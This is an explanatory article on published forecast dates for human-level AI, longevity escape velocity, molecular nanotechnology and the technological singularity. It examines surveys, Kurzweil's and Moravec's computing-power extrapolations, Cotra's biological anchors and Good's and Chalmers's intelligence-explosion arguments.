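# Forecast dates for human-level AI, an end to ageing, molecular nanotechnology and the technological singularity

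## What is being predicted, and for when

Forecasters have predicted dates for four hypothetical developments: artificial general intelligence, medicine that outpaces ageing, atom-by-atom manufacturing and the technological singularity. Many of the dates fall between about 2030 and the early 2050s. Some come from one person's extrapolation of a trend, others from surveys of AI researchers, polls on web forums or the remarks of company heads. The earliest entry in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, a running list of published dates, is Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that by 2000 people would be unable to tell a computer's answers from a human's.

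A forecast needs more than a year. It also needs an event, a probability and usually an assumption or two, but people tend to repeat only the year in public discussion.

### General AI and its neighbours

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a human can. "Strong AI" often means the same thing, but the philosopher John Searle coined the phrase for the claim that a suitably programmed machine would literally have a mind. Forecasts of AGI do not depend on that claim. A system could qualify as an AGI even if it were no better than a competent person at any task, cost more to run than that person's salary, and could not handle physical objects.

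Surveys of researchers usually concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition includes physical work and a condition on price, so it is more demanding than AGI, which could arrive years earlier. Researchers have also given dates for the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. When 2,778 AI researchers answered a survey in October 2023, their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart even though the two descriptions look nearly equivalent, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Any report of what "AI researchers expect" therefore depends on which description it uses.

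Definitions of HLMI also vary. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, surveyed 2,000 members of the American public. Its *High-level machine intelligence* notes that earlier researchers had used a stricter definition, under which machines had to be better than all humans at all tasks. GovAI's median respondent gave a 54% chance of HLMI by 2028 and 70% by 2038. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed experts and people who had read an article about AI on the website The Conversation. According to Timelines Wiki, he used HLMI to mean computers that perform human professions as well as humans do, which is a much lower bar than "better and more cheaply".

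Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. It is a more distant milestone than AGI, which may fall far short of it. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 67.5% thought it was more than 25 years away, and a quarter thought it would never come. Their answers are not evidence that they thought AGI was far off.

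### Ageing and atoms

Longevity escape velocity is reached when medicine adds at least one year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Someone who has 15 years left would ordinarily have a little over 14 a year later. At escape velocity she would still have 15, and beyond it she would have more.

People often confuse longevity escape velocity with biological immortality, which is a risk of death that no longer rises with age. Accidents, violence and infections can still kill a biologically immortal person. If the risk stayed at 1 in 1,000 per year, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, average remaining life would be 1/0.001, or 1,000 years, and half of such people would be dead within about 690 years. Escape velocity depends on the speed of medical progress. A population could fall out of it if research stalled, because its members would still age between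 treatments. Someone whose risk had stopped rising would need no further progress to stay that way.

The best-known date for escape velocity comes from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and author whose forecasts recur throughout this subject. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his remarks at the 2024 South by Southwest festival, where he put it at 2029. He added "if you're diligent", which restricts the claim to people who pursue the best care available. National life tables average over everybody, so they could not easily confirm or refute it. When someone asked whether anyone in the audience would live for 500 years, he answered "Absolutely". That is a far larger claim, because it requires medical progress to continue for centuries, or a permanent cure, and not only to reach a certain pace in 2029.

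Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing by machines that place atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Nanotechnology in the everyday sense already exists in products such as sunscreen, which contains nanoparticles, and computer chips, which have features a few nanometres thick. Manufacturers make these by bulk chemistry or by etching patterns, processes that handle vast numbers of atoms at once without controlling each atom's position. A molecular manufacturing system would instead follow a plan specifying where the atoms go, building an object by repeatedly carrying a reactive fragment to a particular site and bonding it there. Growth in the market for nanoscale materials is therefore poor evidence about whether or when molecular nanotechnology will arrive.

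### Three meanings of "singularity"

Broadly defined, the technological singularity is a point at which technical progress, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast to foresee or follow. Writers have emphasised different parts of this definition.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers says this is what "singularity" now commonly means. For the explosion to continue, each improvement must, on average, lead to at least one further improvement of comparable size.

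Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, focused on the limits of prediction, arguing that people today cannot say what will happen once minds greater than ours are shaping events, much as an observer cannot see into a black hole. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Kurzweil describes the singularity as the merger of human and machine intelligence, and he dates it to 2045 by extending exponential trends in computing. He gave this date in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and repeated it in 2024 in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He expects people to connect their brains to cloud computing during the 2030s and so keep up with their machines to some extent. In an online guide to the singularity, Elon University calls his version a "soft takeoff" and Vinge's, where a self-improving loop produces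 a large jump in a very short time, a "hard takeoff".

Some of these events could happen without the others. If a laboratory's systems began to redesign themselves in 2035 and became superintelligent within months, while no human brain was connected to a machine, Good's explosion would have happened and Vinge's limit on foresight would probably have set in, but Kurzweil's merger would not have taken place. If instead AI research yielded less and less for each unit of effort, machines might improve at a steady and quite predictable rate while brain implants spread until most thinking was partly artificial by 2045. Kurzweil could then claim success, though Good's chain reaction had never started and forecasters could still predict what was coming. Machines might also become somewhat cleverer than any person without being able to improve their own design. Their decisions could be opaque to everybody,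 which would meet Vinge's definition but not Good's or Kurzweil's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a version of this point in 2007. Kurzweil draws smooth curves past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which is in tension with Good, who expects a break in the curve there, and with Vinge, who denies that anyone can draw the curve beyond that point. The word is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing it as one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Neither statement is about the merger of humans and machines, so neither refutes a forecast of 2045 for that event.

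One remedy is to ask about something measurable. AI Impacts, a group that runs large surveys of machine-learning researchers, did this in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The survey asked participants to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then give the chance that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point and within thirty. The question separates the arrival of capable machines from its effects, and the two time limits distinguish an abrupt change from a slow one.

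### How to read a forecast date

F(t) is the probability that an event has happened by the end of year t. A careful forecaster gives several points on this curve, most often the years when F reaches 10%, 50% (the median date) and 90%. According to Timelines Wiki's summary of a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, the 10% years for human-level AI were around 2015 to 2030, the 50% years around 2040 to 2080 and the 90% years around 2100 to 2250. A newspaper that reported only the survey's overall median, 2050, would omit this uncertainty. If a 10% year passes without the event, that doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecaster gave a 90% chance of that outcome.

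Some forecasts depend on an assumption that can shift the date a good deal. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that AI able to automate scientific and technological advance had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His unconditional median is therefore 2060. If such AI is assumed to arrive this century, the median becomes the year by which his unconditional probability reaches one third, half of his figure for 2100. A straight line between his 2036 and 2060 figures, taking the first as exactly 10%, puts that year at about 2050, ten years before his unconditional median.

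The effect grows with the chance that the event never happens. In 2011 one reader of LessWrong, a web forum whose users have a strong interest in AI, put the total probability of a singularity at about 52%. He thought that a singularity, if it came at all, was as likely to come before 3011 as after, but his literal median was around the year 7000. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 is conditional in another way, because it assumes that science continues without disruption and so excludes the possibility of war, economic collapse or a ban on AI research.

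A group's median forecast is the middle person's answer, and its mean is the arithmetic average. A few extreme answers barely move the median but can make the mean useless. LessWrong's 2023 reader survey collected 397 dates for the singularity, with a mean of 2050.8 and a median of 2040. When the organiser removed six dates that were in the past, the mean rose to 2071.3. When he removed eight more, all 2500 or later, it fell to 2058.6. The median stayed at 2040 throughout.

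Medians can also mislead. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025, reused two of LessWrong's questions and got medians of 2035 for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts and 2038.5 for the singularity. Voters chose from 19 fixed years, plus "later" and "never", so 2038.5 is only the midpoint between two neighbouring options, 2037 and 2040. The poll also offered several meanings of "singularity", among them a limit to prediction and explosive economic growth. One participant took it to mean a doubling of physical resources every year or less, which he placed years after AGI. The gap between two group medians can also differ from the typical gap between each person's answers. In a third question, voters predicted when the world would "get crazy". The organiser found that the median for this was about a year after the median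 for AGI, but when he compared each person's two answers, the typical gap was about three years.

Forecasts also differ in whether they date technical possibility or wide use. The researchers' 2116 is a date by which every occupation could be automated, whether or not any employer has done it. Some forecasters would count a treatment that halts ageing in a hundred trial volunteers as success, while others would wait until an ordinary clinic could prescribe it, which might be decades later.

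### A table of dates

The forecasts below are roughly in order of predicted year. Timelines Wiki lists Karnofsky's forecast and the 2012–13 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who appears below, had earlier expected computers powerful enough for human-level AI by 2010.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
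| Ray Kurzweil | 2005, repeated 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2024 | Longevity escape velocity, for diligent people | 2029 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2024 | Nanotechnology and self-improving AI unite humans with machines | 2030s |
| Voters in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* | 2025 | AI does the intellectual tasks of human experts | 2035 (median) |
| Voters in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* | 2025 | Singularity, in several senses | 2038.5 (median) |
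| AI experts, surveyed by Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Human-level AI | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 |
| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI; then intelligence far beyond human | 2040; 2050 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005, repeated 2024 | Singularity, as merger of humans and machines | 2045 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI, if science continues undisrupted | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2021 | AI that automates science and technology | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 |
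| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

Most of the rows are about AI. The nanotechnology entry is the weakest, because Kurzweil's event is a merging of people and machines in which nanotechnology plays a part, and this could happen without any factory that builds to atomic precision. The ageing and nanotechnology dates both come from Kurzweil, so they reflect one man's general view of technological progress and no wider body of opinion. His entries give no probabilities, so it is unclear whether 2045 is his median, his single most likely year or a date by which he is nearly sure the event will have happened.

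### The dates 2037 and 2051

The dates 2037 for AGI and 2051 for the singularity sometimes appear together, but the pair has no confirmed author. One possible source is the 2012 Terasem survey of 818 people interested in transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to enhance human beings. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reports that 56.5% of them expected accelerating progress and then a singularity within the next 50 to 100 years. The survey also asked when the singularity would arrive, and Pellissier gave those answers in another part of his series. But the questions he lists in *Transhumanists* do not ask for the date of AGI, so the survey seems to be a possible source for 2051 at most.

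Mean dates from LessWrong's 2023 survey are surprisingly close to both figures. The mean for AI that does the intellectual tasks of human experts was 2036.8, after the organiser dropped everyone who answered 2023 or earlier. The mean for the singularity was 2050.8, with no answers dropped. The match depends on treating the two questions differently. With no answers dropped from either, the means are 2035 for AI and 2051 for the singularity, and with past dates dropped from both, they are 2037 and 2071. Coincidence seems the more likely explanation.

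Many documented forecasts fall near each date without being the same forecast. Those near 2037 include the forum voters' median of 2035 for expert-level AI, Karnofsky's 10% year of 2036, the researchers' 10% year of 2037 for full automation, and the 70% chance that GovAI's respondents gave HLMI by 2038. These four forecasts concern different events, and two of them give only a 10% chance. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* offers better support for 2037, since in seven surveys the median 50% year for human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. It also lists a 2016 survey whose medians ran from 2056 to at least 2106, depending on how the surveyors framed the question. Moravec's 2050 for intelligence far beyond human and Kurzweil's 2045 are near 2051. The researchers' 2047 is also close, but it is for HLMI, which need not lead to a singularity.

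The fourteen-year gap between 2037 and 2051 may be more informative than either date. Kurzweil's gap is slightly longer, at sixteen years, from 2029 to 2045. Moravec left ten years between human-level AI and intelligence far beyond it, and the medians in LessWrong's 2023 survey, 2030 and 2040, are also ten years apart. Voters on the Effective Altruism Forum left three and a half years. If Good's intelligence explosion ran at the speed of software, a fourteen-year wait would be hard to explain unless chip factories, robots or experiments slowed it down. Whoever first paired 2037 with 2051 was probably either thinking of a gradual transition like Kurzweil's or averaging the answers of people who meant different things by "singularity".

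## Extrapolating computing power to the human brain

Moravec's date of 2040 and Kurzweil's of 2045 come from the same kind of argument, the oldest quantitative case for dates in the 2030s and 2040s. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how many calculations per second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain.
2. Plot how much computing a fixed sum, usually $1,000, has bought over the past century, and extend the curve.
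3. Read off the year in which that sum buys a brain's worth.
4. Add time for somebody to produce the software.

More than half of the 21 entries in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* rely at least partly on hardware trends. In the earliest, from 1970, I. J. Good estimated that human-level AI would arrive in 1993, give or take a decade, based partly on the number of neurons in the brain and the cost of electronics. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom made a similar case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of this century, though ten years later he added that he did not put the probability above one half.

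### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. A retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions per second.

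Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special-purpose chips did the work of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the check is weak. In a published exchange about the paper, Anders Sandberg instead counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10¹⁶, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

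Computers in the late 1990s seemed to be doubling in performance every year, and Moravec expected $1,000 machines to match the brain in the 2020s. He chose a low price because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He also expected software to follow hardware fairly closely. He thought AI had stalled between 1960 and 1990 because most researchers' computers had stayed at about a million instructions per second. When their machines began to double in power every year, programs started to read text, recognise speech and drive across country.

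The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that these examples came from fields where everyone already knew that processing power was the bottleneck. Many AI researchers had avoided such fields and worked on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, which a faster machine would not necessarily increase. He also asked whether the field should fire most of its researchers and give the rest supercomputers if hardware determined the rate of progress.

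Moravec replied with a small model. It assumes that a thousand researchers cost $100,000 a year each, that their computers cost the same, and that the price of computing halves annually. Their machines reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second in year 20. If the funders keep only ten researchers and spend the savings on hardware, the machines reach that speed in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could carry out enough trial and error by then. He thereby conceded much of Hanson's point, since trial and error requires people and time as well as processors.

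Moravec's own dates had already moved a long way. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described the changes:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | Method | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Count of switching operations in the brain | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
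| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which adds fewer than seven doublings to the computing power needed. His assumed budget fell from billions of dollars to $1,000, a factor of more than a million, which adds at least twenty. Most of the delay in his forecast therefore came from his changed view of what people would pay.

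### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) proposed a general law to explain why the trend Moravec extended should continue. Engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, which speeds up progress, and success attracts money, which speeds it up further. Any technique eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects another to replace it. He counts five so far in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

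Kurzweil put the law into equations and refined them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

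The second assumption matters most because it rules out diminishing returns. If good ideas become harder to find, so that the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional only to the square root of computing power, W rises roughly with the square of time instead of exponentially. Kurzweil supports his assumption with the historical price curve, but a curve can fit past prices well without showing which mechanism produced them.

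For the brain he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ for a machine that reproduces the function of each brain region, and 10¹⁹ for one that simulates every neuron and connection in detail. His price curve, fitted to twentieth-century machines, is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

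where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. It reaches one brain (10¹⁶) in about 2023 and ten billion brains (10²⁶) in about 2049.

The first of those years has passed, so the curve can be checked. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* reported in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, whereas his formula implies about 220,000 times as much by 2023. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives another of his figures, half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. That is 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, a twentieth of the 10¹⁶ he had forecast. Both numbers are Kurzweil's own, so the shortfall can't be the result of a critic picking unfavourable machines.

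Price-performance has therefore kept growing exponentially, doubling about every 16 months, but the doubling time has not shortened as predicted. Under the formula, it should have fallen to slightly less than a year by 2023. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in the 2024 book that the singularity was on schedule.

### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil bases his 2029 date for human-level AI on $1,000 buying as much computing power as a human brain. His singularity date needs a further calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines therefore add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷, or 10²⁶, calculations per second, about the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity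 because he thinks the expansion of intelligence is not yet profound enough. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, so the annual addition is 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. In the book, he ties the date of 2045 to this factor of a billion.

AI Impacts objects that he gives no reason for choosing a billion. The number might serve as an upper bound by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but it is unclear why machines that match all of humanity every year would not transform the world. The choice of threshold greatly affects the date. If growth is steady between 2031 and 2045, a threshold of one gives 2031, a thousand gives about 2036, and a billion gives 2045.

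The 2045 date also requires the price of computing to halve every five or six months, because going from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings. Kurzweil's own formula does not reach 10²⁶ until 2049. At the pace since 2005, one doubling every 16 months, $1,000 would not buy that much computing power until about 2074. The choice of 2045 thus depends less on the curve than on an optimistic price and a judgement about how much machine intelligence would count as a rupture.

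### A worked example

The calculation in the first three steps is short:

crossing year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ computing that $1,000 buys now).

If the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, as Kurzweil estimates, and $1,000 bought 5 × 10¹⁴ in 2024, then a $1,000 machine must become 20 times faster to match the brain. That requires about 4.3 doublings (log₂ 20). At 16 months per doubling, this takes just under six years, so the machine would match the brain in 2030.

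The brain estimate would be too low by a factor of 1,000 if a computer had to simulate neurons in detail. Computing power would then need ten more doublings to match the brain, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, which would delay the date by 13 years to 2043. If the estimate is 1,000 times too high, computing power matched the brain in about 2016.

| Brain estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Every 16 months | Every 30 months |
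|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2038 | 2043 | 2060 |

Kurzweil relied on this property in a debate that *Partisan Review* printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). When a fellow panellist suggested that he had underestimated the brain, he answered that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, and a factor of a billion by only 26. His arithmetic was right, given his doubling times. But the fourth step is not logarithmic, so if software takes thirty years longer than hardware, the forecast is wrong by thirty years.

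The choice of $1,000 also has a large effect on the forecast date. Kurzweil's figures imply that a buyer with $1 billion could, in principle, have assembled a machine capable of 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2003, but nobody knew what program would have made it an AGI.

### Biological anchors

Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts a network's numerical settings using a vast number of examples. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system for a while. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reworked the old argument to focus on training computation in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

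Nobody knows how much training that would take, so Cotra used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors. The lowest is the computation one brain performs while growing up, which is 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years). The highest is the computation performed by all nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. For anchors in between, Cotra assumed an artificial network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and estimated the computation needed to train it from experience in machine learning. That amount depends on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Another anchor bases the number of adjustable settings on the size of the human genome.

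Cotra weighted the anchors, giving most of the weight to the brain-sized networks, and combined them into a probability distribution for the computation needed with 2020 algorithms. She then projected how better algorithms would reduce that requirement and how cheaper hardware and larger budgets would make it affordable. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had adopted a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI and partly because training on short tasks now seemed more likely to be enough.

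The model is now dated, because some of its inputs can be checked against later data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI systems, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. Cotra had assumed a halving every two to three years. Epoch AI puts the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the childhood anchor, which is the lowest in the model. GPT-4 was not a transformative AI in Cotra's sense, which is evidence against that anchor, at least with the algorithms of the time.

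These rates shorten the forecast considerably. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, wrote in 2021 that Cotra gave a 50% chance that 10³⁵ operations would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, their combined effect grows about 13-fold a year and closes the gap by about 2031. This projection is crude because budgets can't keep growing several times faster than the economy. Cotra limited both spending and algorithmic savings for that reason.

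### Hardware and software

Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. In his 2005 book he argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. As AI Impacts notes, this shows at most that understanding is growing quickly. Kurzweil never measured how many years of work remained, so his argument does not guarantee that the software and hardware will be ready at the same time. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, disputed Kurzweil's rates of progress in both brain science and AI.

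The computer scientist Scott Aaronson went further in *The Singularity Is Far*. He thought a field could be succeeding without being on course to reach its final goal within our lifetimes, and if forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away. Language models have since made that guess look much too long, but they have not vindicated Kurzweil's preferred route of copying the brain, because their developers trained them on text instead. Kurzweil did mention this other route in his 2001 essay, where he wrote that computers would learn to read and their owners would then have them read the world's literature.

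Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI forecasting, argued in 2021 that progress in software may depend on hardware. He said that over the history of AI, computing power grew by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers grew by only a few orders of magnitude, so hardware explains more of the progress. Faster machines also let researchers run more experiments and discover methods that work only at large scale.

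In a rough test using chess, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared a modern program with Fritz, which won the computer world championship in 1995. With modern algorithms, a team could have won that year at about a fiftieth of the computing cost. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than a thousand, which favours Shulman's view. But Christiano added that the comparison reverses if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not reach it on any practical amount of hardware. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy made a similar point by asking whether ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 on any computer. So hardware may drive most of the progress over a long period and still be useless until somebody finds the right algorithm, and a forecast date depends on when that happens.

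### S-curves and the "knee"

Exponential growth usually levels off, giving an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil accepts that each computing technique follows such a curve. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Moravec pointed out that earlier warnings of an end to progress had been wrong. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips approached three micrometres, experienced engineers explained in print why progress would soon stop. Manufacturers then adopted solutions that had existed in laboratories for years, and progress sped up.

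This record justifies some confidence that a successor will appear, but doesn't show that one will arrive on time or improve as fast. The slower growth since 2005 is consistent with a late or partial handover. Slower growth delays the crossing without preventing it. In the worked example, lengthening the doubling time from 12 to 30 months delays the crossing by seven years if 10¹⁶ is enough and by more than twenty if the brain needs 10¹⁹.

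An exponential curve also has no special point at which a singularity could fall. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, wrote that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. But a quantity that doubles every year does so everywhere on the curve, and the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. The knee appears about 13 years later on a graph whose vertical axis runs to a million than on one whose axis runs to 100. A reader in 1990 or 2040 could therefore choose a scale that put the knee in their own decade.

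Kurzweil replies that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for growth that stays finite but becomes so steep that unenhanced people experience it as a break. This position is coherent, but it means the date comes from human limits, not from the shape of the curve, and he has no measurement of those limits. In the comments on his essay, Aaronson noted that a literal singularity could follow if the duration of each burst of growth shrank exponentially, which requires growth faster than any ordinary exponential.

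### Yudkowsky's case against brain comparisons

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected every version of this approach, from Moravec's to Cotra's. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs carries almost no information about when engineers will build human-level AI. According to AI Impacts, he had used the method himself in 1996, extrapolating hardware progress to predict a singularity in 2021.

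An example about electricity, which a commenter on the essay touched on, illustrates the objection. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A forecaster in 1950 could have estimated how many watts the machines of the day would need to match it, then predicted when AI would arrive from the growth of power supplies. Even with an accurate figure for the brain, her date would have been worthless because she didn't know how efficient future machines would be. Cotra's estimate of the computation needed with 2020 algorithms may have the same defect if the first AGI uses methods that nobody had in 2020.

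This does not mean that AGI is far away. In an earlier comment on Aaronson's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people who do not know how to build something mistake their ignorance for evidence that it is far off. Heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years off or impossible a century before it was achieved, and it still did five years before. He thinks forecasters have very little information about whether AGI is near or far.

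Shulman replied that a forecaster who uses inputs at all should give the most weight to computing power, since it has changed the most. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had also misread the record. In his 1988 book, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to match the brain's computing power before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to match it by 2030. The second date has not yet passed. Other commenters sided partly with Yudkowsky. One complained that Cotra had spread her probability over many anchors with little grounding in engineering, and that most readers would ignore the spread and remember the median.

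Yudkowsky seems right that no anchor identifies the amount of computation an AGI needs. Even so, a wide range of amounts can become a narrow range of dates when computing grows quickly. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If budgets, algorithms and prices kept improving at their recent combined rate, about 13-fold a year, developers would cross that range in about 15 years. If budgets stopped growing, algorithms stopped improving and only prices fell, halving every 16 months, crossing it would take about 75 years. The date therefore depends at least as much on how long companies can keep raising their spending as on anything biologists could measure in a brain.

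## Mathematical models of runaway growth

The price of computing may indicate when a machine could match the brain, but not what would happen next. A singularity after AGI requires feedback, in which AI helps to build better AI. In philosophers' and economists' models of this process, the singularity can come one year after AGI, fourteen years after it, or never, depending mainly on how much each improvement helps to bring about the next.

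### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this also requires that the improvements continue and do not shrink towards zero.

Chalmers set out the missing steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

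1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a gap of fourteen or forty years would fit the argument. Each premise also assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. A war could stop them, but Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that somebody decides not to build such machines or prevents others from building them.

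The usual objection to the first premise is that brains do something no computer program can reproduce, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued. Chalmers replies that even if either is right, the brain could still be a mechanical system. Engineers could then in principle build a machine that used the same processes, whether or not it counted as a computer. His reply supports the possibility of AI but does not include a forecast of when it will be built.

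The second premise fails if the first AI comes from a method that nobody can extend. Brain emulation, which copies a human brain in detail, is an example, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent. Machine learning is easier to extend, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2010, when Chalmers published his paper and brain emulation seemed a more likely route to AI than it does now.

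The third premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Returns might diminish instead, so that a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even infinitely many such improvements would compound to a gain of only about 21%.

Chalmers defends the thesis by suggesting that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns would hold up over dozens of generations. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.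 Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support, though they do not show that it is false.

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it does not determine how quickly intelligence would grow after AGI. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. That would take about four years at one generation a month, or about half a century at one a year.

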